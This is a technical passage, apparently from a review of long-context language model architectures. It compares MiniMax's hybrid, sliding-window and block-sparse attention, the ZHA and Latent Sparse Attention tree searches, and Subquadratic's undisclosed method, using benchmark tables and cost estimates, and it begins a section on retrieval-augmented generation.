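MiniMax then built a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But the team couldn't tell whether the substitute would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that no test had revealed. Harder tasks also require far more computation to distinguish a real difference between two designs from chance. Some problems appeared only late, such as the numerical errors during M1's reinforcement learning.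 Neither the post nor *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives scores for the multi-hop deficit, so outsiders can't judge how big it was.

The other reason was immature software. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax listed three obstacles to getting that saving in a working service:

- Rounding errors build up in a state that the program updates at every token. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again. A KV cache is less sensitive because the program writes each entry once and then leaves it alone.
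- Prefix caching, the sharing of stored work between prompts that begin with the same text, is harder. A fixed-size state has already mixed in everything after the point where two prompts diverge, so the program needs a copy of the state from the right moment.
- In speculative decoding, a cheap model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. If the third draft token is wrong, a program can drop its cache entry. It can't subtract the token from a state so easily, and again needs a saved copy.

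MiniMax expected all three to be solvable, and at least the second has become much less serious. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how the serving software now saves snapshots of the state at intervals and copies one when a new prompt continues from that point. The feature arrived in July 2026 and also works for similar hybrid models. Moonshot AI, which contributed an implementation, reports that over 90% of the input tokens in its coding traffic come from the cache.

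### The sliding-window test

MiniMax also looked for a more efficient attention design for M2 itself. It took M2-sized models that had started with full attention, restricted part of the attention to a sliding window, and continued training them for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Some variants alternated windowed and full layers, while others mixed windowed and full heads within a layer. The team also varied the ratio of windowed to full attention, adjusted the position encoding and added sink tokens. Every variant did worse than full attention at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt.

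*The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives scores for one of these hybrids before fine-tuning:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several hidden facts, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several hidden facts, 128K | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 32K | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128K | 90.0 | 72.0 |
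| HELMET, learning from examples | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| MTOB, Kalamang to English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, English to Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

MTOB asks a model to translate Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book and word list in the prompt. A model can't have learned much Kalamang in training, so it has to combine rules and words from all over the book. The hybrid lost 15 points translating in one direction and almost 18 in the other, about as much as it lost on counting words at 128,000 tokens. It lost nothing on the tests with short prompts. Someone who had looked only at MMLU, MATH and the 32,000-token tests would have concluded that the windows did no harm.

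The results after fine-tuning are less clear. On seven agent tests, in which a model carries out tasks with tools over many steps, the scores were:

| Agent test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web search in Chinese) | 32.8 | 28.7 |
| GAIA-103 (general assistant tasks) | 53.4 | 51.5 |
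| XBench-ds (web search) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |

Full attention scored higher than windowed attention on five of the seven tests, averaging 45.8 against 43.7. Without the telecom test, the averages differ by half a point. The gap on GAIA-103 is two questions out of 103. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes the windowed variants as significantly worse on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens but gives no error margins, so the agent scores are weaker evidence for that claim than the tests before fine-tuning. The paper also doesn't state the window's length or the share of windowed layers in the model behind these tables.

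These figures are for sliding windows, not the Lightning Attention used in Text-01 and M1. A sliding-window layer can't directly access text from before its window, while a Lightning Attention layer keeps at least an imprecise record of older text in its state.

### Why converting a trained model is different

MiniMax had also first trained the windowed models with full attention, and it blames much of the failure on this. Its analysis found that many long-distance attention patterns, such as induction heads and retrieval heads, form early in training and that later training hardly changes them. These heads copy relevant facts from far back in the text.

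Suppose a head in layer 20 has learned to fetch definitions from anywhere in a document, and a conversion then limits it to the last few thousand tokens. It can no longer reach earlier definitions, but the layers above still rely on its output. For the model to recover, a head in one of the remaining full-attention layers would have to learn to fetch those definitions, and the higher layers would have to learn to use the new source. If the model is trained with windows from the start, a windowed head never learns this task, and a head in a full-attention layer can learn it instead.

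MiniMax could have exempted the important heads from the conversion, and it tried to find them with test data, but it concluded that people can hardly think of all the kinds of heads to look for. The post suggests studying GPT-OSS, CWM and Gemma, three model families from other companies that combine windows with full attention. Qwen's comparison of 28-layer models, all trained from scratch, also fits MiniMax's account, since the sliding-window hybrid scored slightly above full attention. But most of Qwen's tests were short, and MiniMax's hybrid had no trouble with short tests either. Someone would have to train an M2-sized hybrid from scratch and test it at 128,000 tokens to separate the effect of conversion from the effect of the windows.

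### How M3 selects blocks

M3, released in June 2026, has about 428 billion weights, uses 23 billion of them per token and accepts up to a million tokens. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, a summary of the model's published settings, the first three of its 60 layers use full attention and the other 57 use sparse attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the sparse method. Like DeepSeek's, it scores the earlier text before reading part of it, but the two methods differ in what they select and which parts of the model use each selection.

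DeepSeek-V3.2 selects individual tokens, and all heads in a layer use the same selection. M3 instead selects blocks of 128 tokens. Its 64 query heads form four groups of 16. The heads in each group share a key and a value, and each group selects its own 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens. Every group's selection includes the block that contains the current token, so the four groups together can read at most 61 different blocks in one layer, or 7,808 tokens.

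The indexer has one query for each group and one key for each earlier token, which all four groups share. It multiplies the two to score every token, and the highest score in a block becomes the block's score. In this invented example, the memo from earlier is split into blocks of two tokens and "when" is the current token:

| Block | Group 1: token scores | Block score | Group 2: token scores | Block score |
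|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo, train | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 5 | 5 |
| leaves, nine | 1, 4 | 4 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| sharp, when | 2, 1 | always read | 1, 1 | always read |

If each group may read two blocks, group 1 reads "leaves nine" and group 2 reads "Memo train", each along with the last block.

Scoring a block by its highest-scoring token prevents a single important token from being missed because its neighbours are irrelevant. If one token in a block of 128 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is only about 0.08, so ranking blocks by their average would favour a block in which every token scored 1. Lai and colleagues contrast their method with MoBA, an earlier design that scores a block by the average of its keys.

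Reading whole blocks is faster because their keys and values lie next to each other in memory, but it can waste much of the token budget. If each selected block contains one useful token, the model reads 2,048 tokens to get 16 useful ones. Lai and colleagues tested blocks of 32, 64 and 128 tokens in a smaller experiment, holding the total number of tokens constant. As the blocks got bigger, the RULER score rose from 72.5 to 73.8 at 8,000 tokens and fell from 66.1 to 64.6 at 32,000. Both changes are small, but the drop at 32,000 is what one would expect if large blocks do more harm in longer texts.

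M3 keeps all entries in the cache, so it saves reading and arithmetic but no storage. By the usual formula, its keys and values take 123 GB for a million tokens at 16 bits per number, and the indexer's keys add about 15 GB. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 0.89 GB. MiniMax advertises a much smaller "memory footprint" than with grouped-query attention, but this can only be true of the data the model reads at each step.

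Keeping an ordinary cache also avoids two of the problems MiniMax had with linear attention. Prefix caching can reuse the stored blocks directly, and vLLM could offer speculative decoding for M3 from the day it was released. vLLM sets its memory blocks to 128 tokens for this model, so that each selected block is also one vLLM memory block.

### Training the indexer to imitate attention

Like DeepSeek, MiniMax trains the indexer to imitate the main attention, with a warm-up under full attention and the same kind of loss. But each group has its own target, the average of its 16 heads' attention weights, whereas DeepSeek combines all the heads of a layer. The method shares the weakness of DeepSeek's, since after the warm-up the loss doesn't correct the indexer when it wrongly leaves out a block.

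Lai and colleagues worked out the procedure on a model with 10 billion weights and found two precautions important. The first is to let the imitation loss change only the indexer. When it could also change the rest of the model, training sometimes broke down within a few hundred steps. Even when training stayed stable, scores on short tasks gradually declined. They attribute this to the model reducing the loss by simplifying its own attention, which makes that attention easier to imitate.

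The second precaution is a warm-up that starts training with full attention. Attention patterns change quickly at this stage, and an untrained indexer would pick blocks almost at random. The warm-up improved both short-task scores and long-text retrieval.

Another version of the same small model let each query read the first block of the text and a sliding window of recent tokens, with the same total budget as the learned selection. Its perplexity on records of agent tasks was higher than the learned selection's throughout training, so choosing by content predicted this text better than choosing by position. No version in the comparison had some full-attention layers, so it doesn't test the kind of hybrid that MiniMax had tried for M2.

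### The indexer's share of the cost

For a text of N tokens, Lai and colleagues count the operations in one layer as follows:

$$F_{\text{full}}=2H_q d\,N^2,\qquad F_{\text{sparse}}=H_{kv}\,d_{\text{idx}}\,N^2+4H_q d\,N\,kB$$

H_q is the number of query heads (64), H_kv the number of groups (4), d and d_idx the lengths of the ordinary and indexer keys (both 128), k the number of selected blocks (16) and B their size (128). The last term is the attention to the selected blocks. It grows in proportion to N, because each new token reads 2,048 tokens however long the text is. The indexer's term still contains N², because the indexer compares every token with all earlier ones. Putting in the numbers gives:

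| Length of text | Saving over full attention | Indexer's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens | 6.4-fold | 20% |
| 131,072 | 16-fold | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 28.4-fold | 89% |
| 8,388,608 | 31.5-fold | 98% |

The saving cannot exceed 32-fold, the ratio of the two N² terms. Beyond about a million tokens, the compute for sparse attention with this indexer grows almost quadratically, as it does for full attention, but remains much lower.

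At a million tokens, the measured speedups were 14.2-fold for prefill and 7.6-fold for decoding. Lai and colleagues mention the overhead of picking blocks and gathering scattered data. Memory traffic alone predicts almost the same speedup for decoding. At 16 bits per number, a layer with full attention reads 2.1 GB of keys and values for each new token. The sparse layer reads only 4 MB of them, but its indexer also reads 268 MB of its own keys, so the total falls by a factor of 7.9.

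For M3 as a whole, MiniMax instead reports a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token at a million tokens, prefill over 9 times as fast, and decoding over 15 times as fast. The comparison with M2 favors M3 on decoding because M2 has eight key-value heads per layer and M3 has four, which halves the cache by itself.

### The comparison with full attention

To test quality, Lai and colleagues trained three models with 109 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention throughout. Another switched to sparse attention after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third used full attention for the first 2.6 trillion tokens and was converted to sparse attention over the last 400 billion. The converted model then trained on another 140 billion tokens of long text before the tests at 128,000 tokens.

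| Test | Full attention | Sparse from near the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8K tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32K | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RULER, 128K | 72.0 | not reported | 72.1 |
| HELMET, 128K | 46.5 | not reported | 45.9 |

On the 30 benchmarks in the main comparison, the model with early sparse attention beat the full-attention model on 24. The converted model did better on 14, worse on 15 and the same on one. Some of the gains are suspiciously large, such as 12.8 points on a test of understanding web pages. Each model was trained only once, so chance differences between runs may account for much of these gains. The table is better evidence that sparse attention did no general harm than that it helped.

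Conversion worked much better here than it had with sliding windows. On RULER's word-counting tasks at 128,000 tokens, the converted model lost 1.4 points, while the windowed M2 lost 18 on the most-common-words task, though the models and exact task mix differ. A likely reason for the improvement is that an attention head can still fetch definitions from far back, as long as the indexer selects the right block.

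The paper acknowledges a remaining gap in long-context retrieval and suggests longer sparse training, a larger budget or a better scoring function to close it. The gap appears in only some retrieval tests. At 128,000 tokens, the converted model was 2.2 points ahead on finding hidden facts but 2.1 points behind on HELMET's tasks of ranking passages and answering questions from them. It also scored one point lower on both answering questions about documents and following chains of variables, the RULER tasks closest to the multi-hop reasoning on which the Lightning Attention hybrid had done poorly.

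No comparison with full attention went beyond 128,000 tokens. At that length, each group reads 1.6% of the text and the saving is 16-fold. At a million tokens, each group reads 0.2% and the saving is 28.4-fold. M3's own results can't show how it compares with full attention at that length, because there is no full-attention version of M3. Its score of 83.5 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, is also little evidence of how well it handles long contexts, because MiniMax discarded the whole history whenever it passed 64,000 tokens.

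MiniMax's 2025 argument against hybrid attention also applies to M3's design. The company abandoned the hybrid because it looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks in small models but fell short in a larger one. The published evidence for M3 is mainly standard benchmark results from a model a quarter of M3's size.

### Moonshot's opposite conclusion

In October 2025, the month of MiniMax's post, Zhang and colleagues at Moonshot presented their hybrid Kimi Linear as better than full attention.

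The two results are compatible because the companies tested different designs. Kimi Linear's state layers can overwrite an old value and Lightning Attention can't, a difference that mattered in Moonshot's small-scale memory tests. Text-01 also had only one full-attention layer in eight, compared with one in four for Kimi Linear.

Kimi Linear's scores don't entirely dispel MiniMax's worry. The model did slightly worse than full attention on Frames, the test with multi-hop questions, and at 48 billion weights it was small enough that a deficit could have gone unnoticed. Moonshot AI has since built the much larger Kimi K3 on the same principle, and reports a BrowseComp score of 90.4 for it with a million-token context and no trimming of the history. That score would be hard to reach for a model that couldn't link facts across a long session. But K3 has no full-attention counterpart to compare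 it with, and its training data and other components also changed, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the state layers.

MiniMax's M1, M2 and M3 differ as much in size, data and training as in attention design. Their sequence is good evidence that one linear hybrid disappointed its developers and that adding sliding windows to a trained model made it worse at using long texts. It doesn't show that hybrids fail in general, and MiniMax has published no test of a state layer that can overwrite what it has stored.

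The two companies' designs have since become more similar. Raschka notes that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro also uses sparse attention in the layers that look up individual tokens. The companies still disagree about layers with a fixed-size state, which make up about three quarters of K3.1 Pro and none of M3.

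## Searching stored tokens without scoring each one

The indexers in DeepSeek's and MiniMax's models pick a few thousand tokens for attention to read by scoring every stored token or small group of tokens, so doubling the length of a prompt quadruples the scoring. Lufkin and colleagues report that near a million tokens, sparse layers spend 60 to 90% of their time on this scoring. In October 2026, two research groups published ways to search the cache with less computation. Subquadratic, a startup, sells a model that it says also does this, but it keeps its method secret.

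### The indexer as the bottleneck

In a layer like those of DeepSeek-V3.2, the indexer needs less arithmetic than the attention it selects tokens for, up to a context of about 52,000 tokens. In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, which describes one of Subquadratic's models, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues calculate that the indexer needs 16 times as much arithmetic as the attention at a million tokens and 190 times as much at 12 million.

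*LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek-type indexer takes up to 90% of a layer's time at about a million tokens. In *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026), Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues timed a layer of Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which scores only one entry for every four tokens. At ten million tokens, the indexer still took 98% of the layer's prefill time. An indexer that took no time would have made the layer another 58 times faster in prefill and 8.9 times faster in decode.

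Serving many users at once doesn't remove the wait for the indexer at each step, because the cache limits how many long requests fit in a batch. On the test machine in *Multi-layer Indexer*, the limit was six requests of 128,000 tokens or two of 195,000.

Most ways to reduce the scoring computation, such as merging four tokens into one entry or sharing one selection between layers, only divide it by a fixed number. The candidate pool that DeepSeek uses in V4.1-Flash still requires one layer to score the whole text. The LongCat method scores blocks of tokens first and then the tokens inside the best blocks, but the number of blocks still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

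### A tree of summaries

A tree adds levels as the text grows. In a simplified version, a program summarises every 16 tokens, then every 16 summaries, and so on. After five rounds, one root covers 16⁵ = 1,048,576 tokens. For each query, the program scores the 16 nodes below the root, keeps the best four, scores their 64 children, and repeats these steps down to single tokens.

| Tokens under each node | Nodes at this level | Nodes scored |
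|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 16 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 64 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 64 |
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 64 |
| **Total** | | **272** |

An indexer that scored every token would compute nearly 4,000 times as many scores as a search through the tree. If the text were 16 times as long, the tree would have one more level and the search would compute 64 more scores.

This method can miss relevant tokens because it never checks the tokens below a node it rejects. If one of the 65,536 tokens under a node holds the answer but the node's summary reflects the other 65,535, the search drops that branch at the first step.

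### Reference queries

Zyphra Hierarchical Attention (ZHA), the method of Lufkin and colleagues, tries to prevent this with summaries that estimate how much attention a whole chunk would receive. Leaving out the usual division by √d_k, the logarithm of a chunk's total attention, before the softmax divides by the sum over the whole text, is

$$F(q)=\log\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j}$$

To avoid summing over the chunk's keys for each new query, the program computes the sum once, for a reference query r. It averages the chunk's keys, weighting each key by its attention weight under r, and stores this average k̂ together with a number b. The estimate for a new query q is q·k̂ + b. The program chooses b so that the estimate is exact when q equals r.

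For example, suppose keys and queries are single numbers and the query for "when" is 1. The chunk "leaves at nine sharp" has the keys 0, 0, 6 and 0, because only "nine" is relevant. A second chunk has four mildly relevant tokens, each with the key 2. The table gives each chunk's total attention (e^F) and two estimates of it.

| Chunk | True total | Estimate with r = 0 | Estimate with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
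| leaves at nine sharp | 406 | 18 | 314 |
| four mildly relevant tokens | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With r = 0, the summary is the plain average of the keys, so the three irrelevant tokens outweigh "nine" and the search ranks the wrong chunk higher. With r = 0.5, "nine" gets 87% of the weight in the summary, and the right chunk ranks higher by a wide margin.

No single reference query suits every later query, so the main versions of ZHA use 16 and take the highest of their estimates. Because F curves upwards, a straight-line estimate never exceeds the true value, so the highest estimate is the closest. The program builds each higher level by applying the same method to the summaries in the level below.

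ZHA trains only the reference queries, which add 81,920 parameters to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's nearly 35 billion. Lufkin and colleagues trained them on a billion tokens, in texts of 32,768 tokens, to match each chunk's share of the model's real attention at every level of the tree. The remaining mismatch, measured as KL divergence, was 0.02 for chunks of 4 tokens and 0.32 for chunks of 4,096. The summaries are therefore least accurate at the top of the tree, where a wrong choice discards the most text.

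### How many branches to open

The simplified tree always keeps four nodes. ZHA instead ranks the candidates at each level by estimated attention and keeps the smallest set whose combined share of the total reaches p. Suppose p is 0.8. If four candidates have estimated shares of 85, 10, 3 and 2%, the search keeps only the first. If the shares are 30, 28, 22 and 20%, it keeps the first three. Each attention head searches the tree separately and, at the bottom, attends to every token in the chunks its search has reached, plus the first token of the text and the current unfinished chunk.

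This lets the amount of reading vary with the task. With three levels of 16-fold chunks, p = 0.9 and about 64,000 tokens of context, a typical search opened 0.44% of the chunks on RULER, 5.0% on software repairs and 7.4% on novels. Within RULER, it read about three times as much on tasks that involved counting words or telling similar facts apart as on tasks that involved finding one fact in repetitive filler.

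However, the losses compound across levels. If the estimates are accurate, three levels that each keep 90% of the attention would together keep about 73%, though the measured figure was close to 80%. Six levels that each keep 70% would together keep about 12%. A six-level tree with that setting solved 44.0% of the 2026 AIME competition problems, compared with 93.1% for full attention.

### ZHA on existing models

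Lufkin and colleagues mainly tested two trees on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The deep tree had six levels with chunks of 4, and the wide tree had a single level of 256-token chunks. With p = 0.95, both matched full attention within the noise on mathematics, science questions, agentic coding and LongBench v2. The one exception was RULER at 256,000 tokens, where the deep tree scored 93.3% and full attention scored 96.0%.

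With the wide tree, computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text, because the number of 256-token chunks grows in proportion to that length. The same is true of any tree with a fixed number of levels, so the tests of depth matter most for judging the method's promise. Among trees whose top nodes each covered 4,096 tokens, deeper ones kept their RULER accuracy while reading fewer tokens. This is encouraging, but longer texts also require each top node to cover more tokens, which lowered accuracy.

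The deep tree takes up a lot of memory. With 16 reference queries, its lowest level stores 16 summary keys for every 4 tokens, and all six levels together store about 5.3 per token, while the cache holds only one key and one value per token. A much smaller tree, with one reference query and two levels of 8-fold chunks, scored 92.7% on RULER with p = 0.7.

ZHA also beat MiniMax's block selection by 12.7 points on LongBench v2 while reading about the same share of the text. The comparison puts MiniMax's method at a disadvantage because the Qwen model's own weights stayed fixed, whereas MiniMax lets the whole model adapt to sparse attention.

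Results were worse on Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, whose attention has no positional encoding. Its reasoning and coding scores stayed close to the original model's, but its RULER score fell by 10.2 points with the wide tree and 25.3 with the deep one. Lufkin and colleagues suggest that attention without positional encoding may be more diffuse, which would fit the irregular curves they measured for this model on the six novels. Kimi K3's attention also has no positional encoding, so this weakness could prevent ZHA from being used in some of the largest open models.

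### ZHA's speedups are predictions

Lufkin and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of tokens read, but they estimated the speedups with a performance model. They have not released optimised GPU code. The model calculates the time for each step from the arithmetic, the memory traffic and the number of processor units that would be busy. For a light tree with one reference query, chunks of 8 and p = 0.75, they predict that ZHA becomes faster than full attention at about 48,000 tokens and faster than MiniMax's method at about 480,000. At a billion tokens, they predict that ZHA would be about 400 times as fast as full attention and about 55 times as fast as MiniMax's method.

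The predicted speedup at a billion tokens assumes a tree with five levels, but the tests stop at 256,000 tokens, so nobody has tested whether the answers would still be good at a billion. If the share of attention kept at each level, p, is 75%, five levels keep only 24% of the total. Raising p would protect the total, but with many levels p would approach 1 and the search would open nearly every node near the top, so computation would again grow quadratically with the length of the text. Lufkin and colleagues conclude that the total share kept has to fall slowly as the tree deepens, at a rate that depends on how attention spreads out in very long texts.

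### Grouping tokens by content

ZHA's chunks consist of neighbouring tokens, which may have little in common. Grouping tokens with similar keys gives a summary that resembles each key in the group. Suppose every key has length 1 and a group's summary is the average of its keys, scaled back to length 1. A query that matches one key perfectly scores 1 against that key. Against the summary of a group of 16 keys, the same query scores only 0.25 if the keys are at right angles to each other, but nearly 1 if they all point in nearly the same direction.

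*Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) sorts the keys of an entire prompt in this way. One group contained words about the environment from distant passages, and another contained the leading digits of different identification numbers. The second group would help a query find identification numbers but not distinguish the right one from the others.

Latent Sparse Attention, the method of Kubicek and colleagues at Prefrontal AI and ETH Zurich, works in smaller stretches:

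1. It reduces each key to 64 numbers, scales it to length 1 and adds up every four neighbouring keys.
2. Within each stretch of 512 tokens, it repeatedly merges the most similar groups until 64 are left, with an average of 8 tokens and at most 16 in each.
3. For each group, it stores a summary key and the positions of the tokens.
4. Each new token scores the summaries with a single query and opens the best groups until it has up to 4,096 tokens to read. It also reads the first 4 tokens and the last 512.

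The limit of 16 tokens per group and the large reading budget both reduce the risk of missing a relevant token hidden in its group. But the first step still adds up four neighbouring tokens regardless of their content, which can obscure a single relevant token among them.

The flat version of the search scores every summary. Ten million tokens produce 1.25 million summaries, so the computation is still quadratic, with a smaller constant. The tree version arranges the groups in a hierarchy and keeps the best 2,048 nodes at each level.

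The method can be trained in two ways. Distilled LSA (D-LSA) adds the index to a finished model and trains only the small matrices that shorten the keys and queries, using 352 million tokens. Native LSA (N-LSA) is part of the model from the start. It groups the attention's own keys, and needs no separate training target.

### Results at ten million tokens

Unlike ZHA's speedups, these are measured, on Nvidia H200 GPUs with the flat search:

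| Speedup from D-LSA at ten million tokens | GLM-5.3-Flash, over its own sparse attention | Qwen3.8-27B, over full attention |
|---|---|---|
| One attention layer, prefill | 22.7× | 72.4× |
| One attention layer, decode | 4.6× | 42.5× |
| Whole model, time to first token | 2.2× | 9.2× |
| Whole model, time per later token | 2.1× | 2.9× |

For Qwen, the time to first token fell from 76 minutes to about 8. The whole model speeds up less than a single layer does because its other layers take as long as before. At a million tokens, the time to first token improved by only 9% for GLM in the same set-up and by a factor of 1.5 for Qwen. The tree search was slightly slower than the flat one even at ten million tokens, and Kubicek and colleagues expect it to be faster in prefill only beyond that length.

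On RULER at ten million tokens, Qwen scored 63.9 with D-LSA and 59.9 with full attention. Kubicek and colleagues built PaperTrail, a test that hides invented facts in a large collection of recent scientific papers and asks questions that often require linking several of them. On that test, Qwen scored 29.1 with D-LSA and 19.8 with full attention. Both comparisons somewhat favor D-LSA, because Qwen's position encoding was stretched 40-fold to reach this length and full attention may handle that poorly. The RULER scores also come from only 20 prompts for each of 13 tasks, so the four-point gap could be due to chance.

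GLM with D-LSA stayed within 3 points of its original sparse attention up to a million tokens and trailed it by up to 8 points between two and five million. On GLM, the tree search scored 55.8 on RULER at ten million tokens, compared with 66.8 for the flat search, though it did about as well as the flat search on Qwen. GLM and Nemotron both lack explicit positional encoding, so each tree method did poorly on a model of this kind. Two models are too few to establish the cause, and GLM's attention was already sparse before the conversion.

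To represent older methods, Kubicek and colleagues also searched a tree built from blocks of eight neighbouring tokens. At a million tokens, this tree scored about 63 on RULER with both models, compared with 78 (Qwen) and 88 (GLM) for their own tree. Grouping tokens by content probably helped, but their tree also had a trained index, which the other lacked. They didn't test ZHA, whose reference queries address the same problem.

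The evidence for N-LSA comes from a hybrid model with half a billion weights. At 128,000 tokens, the model scored 32.2 on RULER with N-LSA, close to the 34.7 the same model scored with full attention. Two methods that select blocks of neighbouring tokens scored 19.2 and 14.6. Training on long texts took about a fifth less time with N-LSA than with full attention.

### SubQ and its undisclosed method

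The company Subquadratic launched in May 2026 with the promise of a 12-million-token context. Its *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) says that in its method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), each query selects positions by content and attention is then exact over those positions. It also says that the computation needed for selection grows only in proportion to the length of the text, which is slower than with a tree. The technical report by Ramirez and colleagues puts the mechanism "outside the scope of this report".

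According to its developer, SubQ 1.1 Small needs 64.5 times less arithmetic for attention than full attention does at a million tokens, and compares 0.13% of token pairs at 12 million. Both figures fit a fixed budget of about 8,000 tokens per query, or 16,000 if the developer also counts pairs that the mask rules out.

The report's comparison with DeepSeek leaves out the disputed computation, which is the work Subquadratic's method does to select tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the report lists 71.0 trillion operations both for DeepSeek's attention without the indexer and for a complete layer with Subquadratic's method. The two figures match at every length up to 12 million tokens. The claimed 191-fold advantage at 12 million tokens therefore assumes that Subquadratic's selection requires no computation.

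The speed tests include actual running time. One attention layer ran 56 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 at a million tokens, although FlashAttention-2 dates from 2023 and has newer versions.

The model began as another developer's open model with a 262,000-token context. Subquadratic replaced its attention and trained it on roughly another trillion tokens, according to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026). The resulting model found a single hidden code in 49 of 50 texts (98%) of 12 million tokens each, though one caption in the technical report gives 100%. A unique code in ordinary prose is the easiest kind of fact to find, and the report has no harder test at that length. Across all 13 RULER tasks, the model scored 99.12% at 128,000 tokens.

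Savant, released on 2 December 2026, accepts 4 million tokens. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an average of 92.6% on RULER at that length. RULER is a far better test than finding one hidden code, because it includes similar-looking facts and word counts. Every method lost most on these tasks in the tests by Kubicek and colleagues, so Savant's scores on them would be more informative than its average.

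Savant takes 10.28 seconds to produce its first token after a million tokens of input and 45 seconds after 4 million. Four times the text takes 4.4 times as long, which is close to the proportional growth Subquadratic claims. If a small part of the computation grows quadratically, it could still become noticeable in longer texts. Subquadratic also claims that this model does 575 times less arithmetic per layer than full attention, and for this model the count includes the work of selecting tokens.

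The chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson (2026) of the technology news site SiliconANGLE that the company started with 4 million tokens to give customers time to adjust. There may also be a technical reason, since Ramirez and colleagues mention numerical precision problems from about 8 million tokens.

### Outside checks on SubQ

Subquadratic says that Appen, which supplies data and testing for AI developers, independently verified the benchmark results of SubQ 1.1 Small. Verifying scores doesn't show how the selection works or whether the compute it needs grows as claimed.

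Subquadratic had earlier advertised a score of 86.2% for its first model on MRCR v2, the test of telling near-identical items apart. *Introducing SubQ* gives 83 for a research version and 65.9 for the production model, and a third party verified only the 65.9. GPT-5.5 scored 74. The June report gives no MRCR score. Ramirez and colleagues explain that versions with higher MRCR scores often did worse on the company's own trial tasks, which staff graded. That may be true, but a poor selection method would also be likely to score badly on MRCR.

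In May, critics objected that the company had run each benchmark only once and had published no method. The commentator Dan McAteer wrote that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or "AI Theranos", after the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. The AI researcher John Rysana thought SubQ was unlikely to be a hoax and saw it as a good implementation of existing ideas about subquadratic attention.

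ZHA and Latent Sparse Attention support that milder view by showing that a model can find most of what it needs without scoring every token. But outsiders can't tell whether Subquadratic's method uses summaries, or how it handles a token that a summary hides. Customers can now at least time Savant at several context lengths and test it with millions of tokens of similar-looking facts.

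## Fetching passages and stored entries from outside working memory

Some collections are too large for any context. *MegaMem* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) answers questions from more than 500,000 company documents totaling about 650 million tokens. With that much text, a program has to search a store outside the model and bring small parts of it into the context. The store can hold plain text or the keys and values that the model computed when it first read the text.

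### How text retrieval works

The usual name for searching a text store and giving the results to a language model is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, use a simple version to answer questions about novels:

1. A program cuts the novel into passages of 512 tokens.
2. An embedding model, a small language model trained for this purpose, turns each passage into a vector. Its training brings the vector of a question close to those of passages that might answer it.
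3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the program picks the three passages with the most similar vectors.
4. The language model receives these passages along with the question and writes its answer.

The first two steps happen once per book. The program chooses passages again for each question, and a poor choice doesn't harm the next question because the store still holds the whole text.

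A program can also search by words, using an index that lists the passages containing each word. BM25, a standard scoring rule, gives a passage points for each question word it contains, with more for rarer words. In a book of 2,000 passages, a word found in ten of them adds about 5 points and a word found in half of them about 0.7, before adjustments for repetition and passage length. This works well for names and serial numbers. But if a reader asks about a coat that appears in the story as an "ulster", an old kind of overcoat, the index has no match for "coat". An embedding model may place the two words close together.

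Larger systems combine several searches. In MegaMem, a small model writes up to three short statements about each passage, and the program searches both the passages and the statements, using several wordings of the question. It merges the lists by giving each passage 1/(60 + rank) points for every list it appears in, multiplied by that list's weight. With equal weights, a passage that comes fifth in one list and eighth in another gets 0.030 points, while one that comes first in a single list gets 0.016. A slower model then reads each of the top passages together with the question and reorders them, and the best ones fill a fixed budget. The answering model receives only original passages, because a short statement may leave out a date or an exception.

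Song and colleagues report that MegaMem raised the overall score on 400 questions from 68.2 to 82.3. In a test with different questions and settings, it scored only 58.0 on 250 million tokens, so these scores depend heavily on the set-up.

### What retrieval saves

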